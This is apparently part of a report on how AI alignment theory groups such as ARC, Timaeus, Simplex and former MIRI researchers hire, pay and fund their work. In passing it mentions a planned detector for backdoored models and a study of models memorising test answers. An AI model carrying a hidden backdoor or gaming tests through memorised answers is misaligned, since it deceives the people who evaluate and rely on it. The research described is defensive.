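A new alignment team at Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit, used a much cheaper method. It paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours writing a research proposal, graded the proposals anonymously, and hired seven researchers (Draganov and Robertson 2026, *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team*). The payments came to about $10,000, or $1,400 per hire. Draganov thinks the proposals and references alone would have measured research ability about as well as the whole process, and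 used interviews mainly to judge whether people would fit in. The team had only just started work, so it's too early to judge the method.

A doctoral student can often spend a summer visiting ARC in Berkeley, but someone with a permanent job may have to resign for a one-third to one-half chance of being kept on. This probably skews ARC's recruitment toward people who are young or between jobs. ARC is somewhat flexible about the length of visits, and it has been open to discussing remote or part-time work.

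ARC can sponsor foreign hires for an H-1B, the usual US work visa for skilled staff, at any time of year. Employers normally have to enter a lottery because the government limits the number of new H-1B visas, but ARC is exempt from the limit.

#### Who gets in

ARC has slightly changed what it looks for in applicants. In 2021 it wanted people who could invent algorithms and counterexamples, and it was happy to consider applicants who had never done research. By 2023 it had a greater need for people with a strong background in mathematics, physics or computer science, because its work had run into concrete problems in those subjects. In 2025 it added a second stream for people with some theory and some practical machine learning. On its current page, ARC again puts theory first and lists machine learning experience as a plus.

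The people ARC has hired fit this description. According to the 2026 version of MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, Hilton has a doctorate in set theory and worked at OpenAI before joining. Lecomte's Stanford doctorate included research on computational complexity, and Winer's background is in statistical physics. Wu had already worked on other approaches to interpretability, including singular learning theory.

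#### How many permanent jobs a year?

ARC gives no yearly number of visitors, but it said in both its 2023 and 2025 postings that it has zero to three temporary team members at a time. If the average is 1.5 and each stays ten weeks, ARC would host about eight visitors a year. If between a third and a half of them get offers, that makes about three or four offers a year. Some people will decline, so two or three permanent hires a year would be a reasonable expectation.

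The team lists suggest a lower rate, about 1.5 hires a year. At that rate, ARC would need only three to four and a half visitors a year, or fewer than one at a time on average, which is well within the range of zero to three. Some temporary staff may also have stayed longer than ten weeks, which would reduce the number of visits.

Hiring pauses are another likely reason for the gap. ARC stopped hiring in January 2024 and expected to start again in the second half of that year. It stopped again in April 2025 and expected to reopen around August. If it reopened on schedule both times, it was closed to new applicants for at least ten of the 39 months between the 2023 and 2026 lists. During the 2024 pause, people could still submit expressions of interest, but ARC didn't plan to process them until hiring resumed. ARC gave no reason for either pause in its notices.

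The MATS program is a second way into ARC. In 2026 all five of ARC's researchers were available as mentors, and scholars work in ARC's Berkeley office. Each scholar meets their mentor for at least an hour a week, and two or three hours is not unusual. ARC asks for mathematics, physics or computer science at the level of a strong undergraduate from a top-20 university. It also wants scholars who might be interested in joining full time by September 2027, so it treats the program partly as recruitment. Scholars are paid less than ARC's staff. *MATS Research*, a listing by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports a stipend of about $19,000 for the Winter 2027 program, which closed to applications in September 2026.

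MATS doesn't list how many scholars ARC accepts. If each of the five mentors took one, and ARC hired a third of them, a single cohort would yield 1.7 permanent researchers, more than ARC has hired in an average year from all sources. So ARC probably either takes fewer than five scholars per cohort or hires a smaller share of them than of its visitors.

ARC seems most likely to make one to three permanent hires a year, and even three would be a lot for a team of five to absorb.

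In the autumn of 2026 ARC was hiring researchers, mainly as visitors, and taking expressions of interest from engineers who could automate its research. It had no timetable for filling the engineering posts.

### How Timaeus and Simplex recruit

Timaeus began by hiring contractors. In September 2023, a month before the organization launched, its founders published *Open Call for Research Assistants in Developmental Interpretability* to fill between one and four posts. They received 70 applications and invited ten people to interview.

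The *Open Call for Research Assistants in Developmental Interpretability* also says that more than half of the applicants could have improved their applications just by tidying up their public code or making a personal website. It describes quite a few applications as really bad, with unanswered questions or an unrelated background. But the founders turned away a fair number of decent candidates who wanted part-time work, and they expected to have made mistakes.

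In July 2024 Timaeus advertised for two more assistants on six-month contracts. The interview spent half an hour on the candidate's background and half an hour on coding for research, where Timaeus expected candidates to use language models. By 2025 the process was longer, with one or two paid four-hour assessments, a call with the leaders, a technical interview and references. Neither process tests whether someone can prove theorems. In spring 2026 applicants for every role also had to describe a project that showed they would be a good fit, which is probably a better way to assess a mathematician.

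In that round, Timaeus preferred theorist candidates with a doctorate in mathematics, mathematical physics or theoretical computer science. Candidates had to be comfortable proving theorems and able to connect them to testable predictions. They didn't need to know singular learning theory in depth, and programming was only a plus. Like ARC, Timaeus assumed that a good mathematician can learn the alignment part on the job.

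Timaeus was also launching a fellowship for tenured faculty and other experienced researchers, who would contribute to its research while keeping their existing positions. A tenured professor who moves to a nonprofit gives up a job for life to join an employer that may have only a year's funding. Daniel Murfet, Timaeus's director of research, had made that move, but an employer can't count on finding many people who will.

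Simplex asks for a broader mix of skills. Its scientists must do rigorous mathematics and work with real models and data, and Simplex prefers candidates with extensive machine learning experience. A doctorate is typical but not required. Senior scientists must have led research before. They direct junior colleagues and help decide what Simplex works on next. Shai and Riechers are especially interested in people whom ordinary hiring might overlook, such as those with unusual careers. Both 2026 posts are in person in Emeryville, next to Berkeley, so Simplex competes with ARC for people willing to live in one of the most expensive parts of the United States.

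### What they pay

| Employer | Date of advertisement | Post | Pay (US dollars) | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 2021, 2023 and 2025 | Researcher | $150,000–400,000 a year | Mostly in Berkeley |
| Simplex | 2026 | Research scientist | $140,000–200,000 a year | Employed by Astera, in Emeryville |
| Simplex | 2026 | Senior research scientist | $180,000–400,000 a year | Employed by Astera, in Emeryville |
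| Timaeus's founders | September 2023 | Research assistant | $17.50 an hour | Remote contract of about six months |
| Timaeus | July 2024 | Research assistant | From $35 an hour | Remote six-month contract, no benefits |
| Timaeus | Early 2025 | Lead, scientist or engineer | $70,000–140,000 a year | Remote, with benefits |
| Timaeus | January 2026 | Scientist or engineer | $50–100 an hour | Remote contract, funded for six to twelve months |
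| Timaeus | Spring 2026 | Scientist or engineer | $80,000–200,000 a year | Remote or at a hub, as employee or contractor |

ARC's salary range hasn't changed since December 2021, so inflation has noticeably reduced its value. The range is also so wide that candidates can learn little from it about what they would earn. Simplex splits almost the same range into two grades, and a senior scientist there can earn twice the maximum for an ordinary scientist.

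In 2025 Timaeus advertised salaries of $70,000 to $140,000, while ARC's started at $150,000, although both allowed for exceptions. Timaeus's range was unchanged when it looked for another engineer that September. Location explains part of the gap, since Timaeus let people work from anywhere, and most places are much cheaper to live in than Berkeley. By spring 2026 the two ranges overlapped. Timaeus's new maximum was $200,000 including a 25% bonus for people who worked at one of its three hubs, or $160,000 without it.

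#### The hourly contracts of early 2026

In January 2026 Timaeus offered contracts at $50 to $100 an hour. It started from salaries of $80,000 to $160,000 and added about 30% because contractors get no health insurance or paid leave. A full-time year of 52 weeks at 40 hours is 2,080 hours, which gives:

- Lowest rate: $80,000 × 1.3 = $104,000, and $104,000 / 2,080 = $50 an hour
- Highest rate: $160,000 × 1.3 = $208,000, and $208,000 / 2,080 = $100 an hour

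The calculation assumes that the contractor works every week of the year. Timaeus's employees got five weeks of vacation plus public holidays. A contractor on the lowest rate who took the same five weeks and another ten days for public holidays would work 45 weeks, or 1,800 hours, and earn $90,000. That is only $10,000 more than the employee's salary.

In the United States, contractors also pay the employer's half of Social Security and Medicare taxes, which would take more than $6,000 of that. The rest is unlikely to cover a year of good health insurance, and contractors get no sick pay. So for an American on the lowest rate, the 30% doesn't quite make up for the missing benefits. Someone in a country with public health care could be better off.

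Each contract was also tied to a specific grant lasting six months to a year, and Timaeus couldn't promise anything longer until it had confirmed more funding. A mathematician who left a three-year university post for one of these contracts would give up a lot of job security.

#### The argument over low pay

In September 2023, commenters on the advertisement argued about the assistants' pay. The founders had $70,000 to spend over half a year. Split four ways, that was $17,500 each, or $35,000 a year. One commenter pointed out that the lowest base salary for a machine learning engineer at Google was $133,000, almost four times as much. Another suggested hiring fewer people and paying them better.

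Jesse Hoogland, one of the founders, replied that academia was the fairer comparison and that $35,000 was normal there for research assistants and doctoral students. The founders were paying themselves even less, and they expected most of their hires to live outside the United States, where the money would go further. A doctoral student on about $40,000 wasn't convinced, because a doctorate at least ends with a qualification that employers recognize worldwide, which a new research project couldn't offer.

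The student had a point, but the founders had little money and still got 70 applications. They also raised pay once they could, doubling the lowest hourly rate within a year. It had nearly tripled by January 2026, although by then Timaeus was hiring scientists and engineers, who normally earn more than assistants.

### Are jobs scarce, or researchers?

Hoogland wrote in the same exchange that funding and open positions were exceptionally scarce, and that there would be enough strong candidates willing to take the pay cut. A month later, Timaeus's founding announcement said that AI safety was short of senior researchers and of people able to mentor newcomers. These claims are mostly about different people, so they conflict less than they seem to.

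There is a strong case that early-career candidates outnumber posts. Application numbers exaggerate the gap, because the same person may apply to ten organizations and many applicants are unsuitable. But even if the only serious candidates at Timaeus were the ten people its founders invited to interview, there were still between 2.5 and ten for each post. Arcadia tested about seven people for every researcher it hired. Neither hiring round was for pure theory, so the ratio for mathematicians could be quite different.

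When Resolution launched under the name Sequent, its founders wrote that a shortage of experienced researchers to join founding teams was one of the things holding back funders. They want 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, and they don't currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. They admit that this may reduce opportunities for those people, and that they may worsen the shortage elsewhere by recruiting the same experienced researchers as everyone else.

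Pay gives this view some support. Simplex will pay a senior scientist up to $400,000, which it would hardly need to do if people who could lead research were easy to find. Timaeus's faculty fellowship also makes most sense if such people are rare and reluctant to move. But Simplex has a wealthy parent, and employers in most fields pay more for experience even without a shortage.

If mentors are the limit, more applicants won't lead to more jobs, and more money will help only slowly. Mentors may find it harder to come up with suitable problems than to make time. A mentor who meets two MATS scholars for two or three hours each a week spends four to six hours on it, a tenth to a seventh of a normal working week. In 2023 ARC's researchers described breaking their questions into smaller pieces for team members, which requires somebody who understands the whole agenda. Matolcsi's long struggle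 to describe that agenda suggests that few people understood it.

A lot therefore depends on how long a newcomer takes to become a mentor. If it takes ten years, organizations that expect superintelligence soon may be right to turn away people who need training, since this does the field little harm in the short run. If it takes two or three, they are giving up mentors they could use before superintelligence arrives. ARC's experience suggests the shorter time. Lecomte, Wu and Winer all joined its permanent staff after June 2023 and were supervising MATS scholars by 2026, though they are only three people and ARC had picked them very carefully.

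## Who pays for them

A few donors pay for nearly all of this work. Before 2026, a new theory group usually started on a small grant from someone who could decide quickly. It then relied on short-term grants for a year or two, until a large funder began covering most of its budget. Timaeus went through all of these stages. ARC raised millions in its second year. Simplex's founders struggled to pay even one employee until they found a rich foundation.

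### Timaeus: from $145,000 to $2.5 million

In the summer of 2023, Timaeus's founders had a research plan but no funding, so they posted a proposal on Manifund, a charity that gives budgets to individuals, called regrantors, who each choose what to fund. The founders wanted funding for six months to find out whether their approach was viable. They had also applied to two other funders, but nobody had promised them money.

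Four regrantors gave Timaeus $143,000 that August, according to Manifund (2026). This was almost all of its starting budget, which Timaeus (2025) puts at $145,000. Jesse Hoogland later said the money let them start months earlier.

The next grant was about three times as large. Manifund gives the amount as $455,000, which combines two awards. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $426,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and $29,400 through Lightspeed Grants, a separate process that ran at the same time. The donor for both was Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype and the source of most of the money SFF distributes.

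By mid-2024 Timaeus had the equivalent of 6.5 full-time staff and enough money to last until January. In *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, the organization's leaders asked Manifund's donors for $670,000 to cover eight months of research. Three quarters of that was for people. Only $55,000 was for computing, less than the $85,000 set aside for the fiscal sponsor's costs and a buffer.

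They received $80,680, which covered less than one month of their planned spending of $83,750 a month. SFF awarded another $343,000 late in the year, but this was a quarter less than SFF and Lightspeed had given in 2023, and the team had roughly doubled in size since then.

In January 2025, Good Ventures gave Timaeus a grant of $1,557,000 in two parts (*Timaeus — Operating Expenses*, 2025). Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving later that year, recommended the grant. If Timaeus spent all of it in 2025, the grant made up 62% of the roughly $2.5 million Timaeus had for the year.

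| Date | Source | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Manifund regrantors | $143,000 | Six-month research project |
| Late 2023 | SFF and Lightspeed Grants | $455,400 | General support |
| 2024 | Manifund donors | $80,680 | Four safety projects |
| Late 2024 | SFF | $343,000 | General support |
| January 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $1,557,000 | Operating expenses |

The table leaves out some smaller grants and a renewal. Manifund (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving gave Timaeus another $2 million in 2025.

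The 2024 request illustrates why theorists prefer general support. Hoogland closed the project in August 2026 with a report on the four studies, none of which had gone as planned. The team never started one. It didn't build the proposed detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, although someone else later succeeded with something similar. A study of whether models had memorized test answers went unpublished, partly because other researchers had reached some of the same ideas. The fourth study turned into a position paper and some later work on reward models.

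Having only 12% of the money didn't help, but Hoogland also blames ordinary changes of priority during research, which would have happened on a full budget too. Donors could fairly feel shortchanged if they wanted those four studies in particular, but they probably have less to complain about if they wanted Timaeus to do whatever looked best at the time.

### Simplex's first search for money

In 2024 Simplex consisted of its two founders, one of whom, Paul Riechers, had recently turned down a tenure-track post in physics to work on it. They wanted to hire two scientists and two engineers for a year, and they too posted a proposal on Manifund. They already had a seed donation from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and had applied to SFF.

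Adam Shai told Ryan Kidd, one of the regrantors behind Timaeus's first grant, that SFF wouldn't answer until the end of September. In the meantime, Simplex had $30,000 in speculation grants, advances that SFF can make before its main decision.

Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $74,000 for Simplex. Of that, $45,000 had already come as speculation grants, so the main round added $29,000. The total was about half the lowest salary that Simplex now advertises for a research scientist. The founders could hardly have built a team on grants of this size, so it is easy to see why Astera, which has an endowment, would appeal to them.

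### How the funders decide

Applicants to Manifund fill out a short public form describing what they want to do, how they would spend the money, what they have done before, how the project could cause harm and who else is funding it. A regrantor who likes the answers can recommend a grant without waiting for a committee. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025.

Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR.AI, publicly explained why he supported Timaeus's 2024 funding request. He was impressed by how quickly the founders had built a team and produced results. He hadn't studied the research in depth, though, and didn't understand singular learning theory well enough to judge it. He was somewhat skeptical because other elegant theories of neural networks had explained rather little. If this one was a dead end, he expected the team to notice and move on to something better.

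That seems a sensible way to risk a small sum on mathematics the funder can't check, though it favors people the funder already knows. Gleave disclosed that he was an informal adviser to Timaeus and that Hoogland worked from an office run by FAR.AI. Manifund allows such conflicts of interest if the regrantor declares them.

In 2024, SFF had twelve recommenders, who each estimated how much good every additional dollar would do at each applicant. An algorithm turned these estimates into grants. Tallinn decided how much to defer to each recommender and could adjust the result.

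In a simplified example, a recommender has $300,000 to allocate. She values the first $100,000 for a theory group at 10 points per dollar and anything beyond that at 4, and she values every dollar for a policy group at 6. She therefore gives $100,000 to the theory group and $200,000 to the policy group. If another funder has already given the theory group $100,000, her first dollar there is worth only 4 points, so she gives all $300,000 to the policy group.

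SFF designed the process to favor applicants that excite at least one recommender over those that everyone mildly likes. This should help theorists, whose work tends to appeal strongly to a few people. Timaeus's 2024 award fits this pattern, since all of it came from the six recommenders on the main track. Simplex's award doesn't, since only $5,000 came from the main track, while $69,000 came from a simulated recommender that averaged everybody's estimates. This suggests that many recommenders liked Simplex a little and few, if any, made it a priority.

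SFF gave ARC $197,000 in the same round. The three theory groups together got $614,000, or about 3% of the $19.9 million that SFF expected to distribute. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) estimates that ARC would have received nothing from an extra $5 million and $110,000 from an extra $10 million. So ARC's grant in that round was limited mostly by how highly the recommenders ranked it, and a somewhat bigger budget would not have changed it much.

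Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder and publicly explains its choices the least. Its two-sentence description of the Timaeus award covers the research topic and its possible value for alignment, but not how the staff judged the mathematics, why they chose that amount or what Timaeus had to show to get a renewal. It also doesn't mention any doubts the staff had, although the grant was nineteen times larger than the $80,680 project that Gleave publicly expressed doubts about.

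Open Philanthropy gives both broad and narrow grants. Its grant to Timaeus was for operating expenses, but around the same time it gave MATS $660,000 for the research projects of one cohort.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has funded research to answer particular questions. It worked with Timaeus on how far a model can be compressed, which matters for security because a smaller file is easier to steal, and paid for the resulting paper. It also has a grant program for outside researchers, the Alignment Project. Funding for particular questions is more useful to a theorist whose methods fit a practical problem than to one who needs two years to find out whether a conjecture is true.

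### ARC's accounts

Most larger US nonprofits file a Form 990 every year. The public version shows income, spending and the pay of senior staff, but leaves out donors' names. The figures below come from copies and summaries of ARC's returns at Grantable, Intellispect and Siviq. Net assets are what an organization owns minus what it owes. For 2021 and 2022, they are calculated from the other figures.

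| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $0.48 million | $0.15 million | $0.32 million |
| 2022 | $4.47 million | $1.43 million | $3.36 million |
| 2023 | $10.04 million | $6.27 million | $7.13 million |
| 2024 | $5.22 million | $9.05 million | $3.30 million |

ARC's revenue grew ninefold in its second year. Part of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which gave ARC grants in March and November 2022. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* lists the second grant as $1.25 million over two years. Timaeus's founders received smaller grants for well over a year before getting one that large. Christiano's reputation is the most likely explanation for the difference.

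These totals are higher than what the theorists received, because until 2024 ARC also housed the evaluations team that became METR. Cause IQ's *Alignment Research Center* lists a $1.846 million grant from the charity Founders Pledge specifically for that team.

#### How long ARC's money would last

In 2024 ARC spent almost $4 million more than it took in because it made a single transfer of $4.55 million to METR. Its other expenses were $4.50 million.

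That is still too high as a guide to what the theorists cost. The evaluations team didn't leave until May, and it spent about $2.09 million before then. Taking this out as well leaves $2.41 million, made up of $1.88 million for the theory program and $0.53 million for administration and fundraising. The runway depends heavily on which of these figures one uses:

| Costs included | Annual cost | Runway from $3.30 million |
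|---|---|---|
| Everything | $9.05 million | 4 months |
| Everything except the METR transfer | $4.50 million | 9 months |
| Theory program and all overhead | $2.41 million | 16 months |
| Theory program alone | $1.88 million | 21 months |

The most reasonable estimate of the remaining organization's runway is 16 months. That may be slightly too low, since some of the overhead was for the evaluations team, but there are stronger reasons to think it's too high. Net assets included $490,000 that METR still owed ARC, and without that money the runway was 14 months. ARC hired three full-time researchers during 2024, and anyone hired partway through the year would cost more in 2025. It also received about $455,000 in donated services and facilities, which don't count as expenses on the form but would have to be paid for if the donors stopped.

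ARC could spend its reserves as it liked at the end of 2024, when donors restricted none of its net assets. A year earlier, they had restricted $1.15 million.

ARC advertises a very wide salary range, but the return also shows what its theorists earned. Hilton, then its president, earned $328,000. Neyman, Matolcsi and Xu each earned between $197,000 and $239,000, and Lecomte earned $137,000, perhaps for only part of the year. The five together earned $1.1 million, a little under half of the $2.41 million. ARC based its salary bands on an outside survey of similar organizations, and Hilton got no raise for becoming executive director.

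#### ARC's money since 2024

ARC's later finances mostly have to be inferred. It filed its 2022 and 2023 tax returns each in mid-November of the following year, so if it kept to that schedule, it filed its 2025 return only a few weeks ago. SFF's award of $197,000 would have paid for about one month of work.

ARC must have raised considerably more than that, because it was still employing five researchers and looking for visitors in September 2026. At the 2024 rate of $2.41 million a year, the 21 months from January 2025 through September 2026 would have cost $4.2 million, about $900,000 more than its reserves. That shortfall is a minimum, because it assumes that ARC's costs didn't rise and that it spent all its reserves, which few directors would do while hiring.

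### Why funders wait for each other

Several funders may want a project to happen, but each would prefer that another one paid, so it could spend its own money on something else. Manifund calls this problem "funder chicken".

Suppose a project costs $200,000 and two funders each consider it worth $300,000 to their goals. A funder that pays comes out $100,000 ahead, while one that leaves the other to pay comes out $300,000 ahead. Both get nothing if neither pays. Waiting is worth $300,000 × p on average, where p is the probability that the other funder pays, and this equals the $100,000 from paying when p is 1/3. If both funders settle at that probability, the chance that neither pays is 2/3 × 2/3, or 44%, even though either would rather pay for the project alone than see it fail.

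Real funders can talk to each other, so the usual result is probably delay. Lightspeed and SFF avoided the worst delays in 2023 by deciding one after the other. Lightspeed set its amounts first, and SFF's recommenders took them into account to avoid overfunding anyone. This is a good use of Tallinn's money, but it also means a grant from one source can reduce the grant from the next, as in the policy group example. One commenter on Manifund's essay remembers an SFF recommender writing that they were less likely to support a project if they expected Coefficient Giving to fund it.

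Waiting to see what other funders do is often the right choice for a funder, but the delay hurts applicants. A theorist with a job offer from a university can't ask it to hold the offer while three foundations wait for each other to decide.

Speculation grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) are one partial solution, because somebody commits early and SFF later deducts the advance from the full award. SFF introduced another in 2025, the matching pledges described in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. It promises to add to outside donations, for instance at two dollars for every one, up to a limit. This gives an outside donor a reason to go first, but the group gets none of the pledge until someone donates.

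The same commenter proposes repaying small funds out of later, larger grants. For example, if a small fund gives a group $50,000 immediately and a large funder later gives the group $500,000, then $50,000 of the larger grant would go back to the small fund to use again. The small fund would then have a reason to seek out projects that the large funder is likely to support, instead of a reason to avoid them. That could be bad for theorists whose ideas don't appeal to the large funder, since they may need independent small donors more than anyone.

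Manifund would like to reward early donors as if they had bought shares. It credits Timaeus with a fifth of the $160 million that Coefficient Giving granted to Resolution, and divides that by the roughly $600,000 Timaeus raised in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. At that rate, the first $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund reports as its whole regranting budget to date.

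The comparison is fun, but I wouldn't rely on it much. If Timaeus deserves a tenth of the credit instead of a fifth, the stake is worth $3.8 million and no longer covers the program's cost. More importantly, the calculation counts a big grant as success. A startup's share price is at least related to expected profits, but a grant to a theory group shows that a funder was convinced, and the funder could be wrong about the research.

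### One large funder or several

A single large grant saves an organization's leaders a great deal of time. Between mid-2023 and early 2025, Timaeus's leaders raised money from at least six sources, several of which had their own forms and deadlines. One proposal, with four research projects and a detailed budget, brought in less than the organization spent in a month. When a large funder agrees to cover most of the costs, the director can return to directing research and offer jobs that last beyond the next grant round.

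Secure funding matters more for theory than for most kinds of research. A project like ARC's cumulant method can take four years, and few people will begin one on a six-month contract.

The obvious danger is that the funder changes its mind. Without the January 2025 grant, Timaeus would have had about $940,000 for the year, enough for four and a half months of its planned spending. Small donors could not have filled the $1.56 million gap quickly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) estimated that Timaeus could use another $100,000 to $450,000, well short of that amount.

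It is also risky for the field as a whole if one foundation pays for most alignment theory, because a few of its staff then in effect decide which mathematics is promising. They may be very good at this, but evidence of whether they chose well takes years to arrive. A mistake could therefore last a long time, and researchers who disagree would have few other funders.

The usual remedy for dependence on one funder is to have several, and larger organizations manage this. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and others. FAR.AI does a lot of experimental work and runs programs for other researchers, so it can appeal to a wider range of donors than a handful of mathematicians can.

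A long list of funders can make a theory group's funding look more independent than it is. By mid-2024 Timaeus had raised money from Manifund, SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Different people made the decisions, but several of these funders relied partly on money from Tallinn. SFF's 2023 round recommended $564,000 of his money for the Long-Term Future Fund, and its 2024 round recommended $90,000 for Manifund. If Tallinn had stopped giving, several of Timaeus's funders would have had less to give at the same time.

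New donors may make theorists less dependent on two or three philanthropists. Manifund says that many of its best regrantors have been employees of AI companies, and it expects a lot of money from people at Anthropic and OpenAI to reach AI safety soon. Organizations independent of the AI developers would then get more of their funding from people who became rich working for those developers.

Jobs that depend on short grants are insecure, even when the funder is generous. Timaeus got about $3.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, if Manifund's figure for the renewal is right, but the hourly contracts Timaeus offered in January 2026 lasted no longer than a single short grant. The length of the next grant may matter more to a job candidate than the number of funders.

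## Groups that study the mathematics of agency

Researchers in agent foundations study agents in general, meaning anything that has beliefs and goals and acts on them, whereas the theorists at ARC, Timaeus and Simplex study neural networks. They try to define agents, beliefs and goals exactly and prove theorems about them. For years their main employer was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which closed its agent foundations team in 2024. The work now continues in a few very small groups and a new team at Resolution.

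### When can an agent trust its successor?

Abram Demski was on the MIRI team until it closed. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he describes tiling agents, a research program on when an agent that can modify itself will preserve properties such as safety. The difficulty is that the new version may be smarter than the old one, so the old one can't predict its actions in detail and has to trust it on general grounds.

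The classic version of the problem comes from logic. Suppose an AI system acts only when it can prove that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. The successor will think of actions that the builder never considered, so the builder can't check them one by one. Instead it needs to prove a general statement about every action a:

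If the axioms prove that a is safe, then a is safe.

The builder already relies on those axioms, but if they are sound, it can't prove in general that whatever they prove is true. By Löb's theorem (1955), a system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway. A builder that proved this for every statement could therefore prove that every action is safe, including starting a nuclear war. So a builder with sound axioms can't approve a successor that reasons as well as it does. It could approve one with weaker axioms, but each generation would then be able to prove less than the one before.

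One response is to replace proof with probability. Logical induction, which Gillen lists among the results the Resolution team wants to build on, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Under certain conditions, a reasoner that uses it learns to trust its own later estimates. Demski is looking for more such conditions. People face much the same problem as the builder when they decide whether to trust an AI system smarter than they are.

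### Why funders find this work hard to support

A definition of trust can't be tested the way ARC's estimates can be scored against the true answer, or the way Simplex's founders could look for their fractal in an actual network. Dovetail, a small group led by Alex Altair and Alfred Harwood, calls the field pre-paradigmatic. According to Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, researchers roughly agree on which problems matter but not on the concepts or methods for solving them. So a funder can't simply ask whether a proposal uses sound methods.

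Dovetail held its first paid fellowship in the winter of 2024–25, funded by a $60,000 grant to Altair from the Long-Term Future Fund. The four fellows were three of the 14 applicants and someone from an earlier project of Altair's, and each earned $25 an hour. By mid-February they had worked about 1,000 hours in total, for $24,000, and had written several explanations of existing research and two posts with small original results, but no papers. Dovetail reports that newcomers spent most of the three months learning the background.

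Altair contrasts this with short projects elsewhere that do lead to papers, including some at PIBBSS, a fellowship program now called Principles of Intelligence. Most of those projects center on an experiment. A newcomer can train a small model, test a hypothesis and write up the answer within three months, even if the hypothesis was wrong, but a failed attempt at a definition rarely leads to a paper. Altair also blames a lack of skill, since some researchers in the field do get results that fast, and admits to having produced no result in three years of research. A funder assessing a researcher with such a record may have little to go on.

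The organizers of AFFINE, a month-long seminar on the least understood parts of alignment, make a similar complaint. They say that every output-driven incentive quietly penalizes slow discussion of confusing questions. When they sought funding to prepare their next event, they budgeted two months of minimum-wage pay for themselves and raised $10,000.

### MIRI: from twenty researchers to none in agent foundations

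MIRI was founded in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky soon decided that such a system would not automatically be moral, and the organization turned to alignment around 2003. It made agent foundations its focus in 2013, according to Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. From 2017 to 2020 it worked mainly on a different, engineering-heavy program.

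The research team was probably at its largest in early 2020. MIRI had hired eight research staff in two years and expected a ninth to bring the total to 20 that February (MIRI, 2019). This was four times as many researchers as ARC has now, but it included software engineers and one person on a six-month trial, so fewer than 20 were theorists. The budget for 2020 was about $6.8 million, or $340,000 per researcher including all other costs. MIRI found most of its recruits at free four-and-a-half-day workshops, and ran eight in 2019.

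A large part of MIRI's money came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a grant of $2,652,500 over two years, which would have covered about a fifth of the 2020 budget. By July 2022, Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more than $14.7 million, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

MIRI planned to add about ten more researchers by the end of 2021 but instead began to cut back. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the engineering-heavy research program it began in 2017 had largely failed. MIRI continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale.

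The leaders then lost hope in technical work in general. In a poll in the fall of 2023, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in nine years. The public and policymakers had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI's leaders expected. MIRI (2023) announced that technical research was no longer its top priority. Its new aim was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. One staff member dissented in a note to Bourgon's update, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best and that its experience in agent foundations could help regulators.

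In June 2024 MIRI announced that the agent foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within the organization, but they had come to doubt that it would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders decided against giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group with its own restricted funding and MIRI as its fiscal sponsor.

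MIRI could have afforded to keep the team. MIRI (2024) expected to spend $5.6 million that year and end it with $16 million in reserve. That was enough for just over two years, which is longer than most theory groups can ever count on. So these theorists lost their jobs because two senior people had changed their minds about the research.

#### What happened to the team

Demski had spent much of the first half of 2024 on the discussions that led to the closure, and then on grant and job applications. In August, a little over a month after leaving, Demski had no grant and opened an account on Patreon, a site where supporters pay a monthly sum. Someone promptly signed up for the most expensive tier, $500 a month. Twenty such supporters would provide $120,000 a year.

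MIRI's secrecy probably hurt its researchers. By 2019 it published only a small part of its research, and Demski felt burned out on secret work, which gets less feedback and seemed to go more slowly as a result. Researchers who publish little also have less work to show future employers.

One commenter on MIRI's announcement drafted an open letter against the closure but dropped it after talking to the team. The commenter came to think the researchers would be better off in an organization that believed in their work, where they could raise money and set their own agenda, and was trying to arrange fiscal sponsorship for them. The researchers had not yet settled on a leader or a common agenda, and an umbrella organization for individual researchers seemed the most likely short-term solution.

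About two years after the closure, three members of the old team, Demski, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, joined Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni at Resolution. They are working on what concepts are, on trust and legitimacy, and on better foundations for game theory. They plan to recruit experienced researchers first, and interns and junior staff later. Gillen worried that Resolution's plan to automate alignment research could also speed up AI in general, and he stresses that joining does not mean endorsing everything else Resolution does.

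### The smaller groups

#### Orthogonal

Tamsin Leake founded Orthogonal to find a mathematically defined goal that a superintelligence could safely pursue. Orthogonal's main proposal was QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval). Suppose a researcher reads a question stored in a file, thinks for a week and saves an answer. QACI would define mathematically what the answer would have been if the file had held a different question, and the AI system would take its goal from such answers. Nobody would need to write down human values directly, but the definition would have to pick out one file on one computer from a mathematical description of the whole universe.

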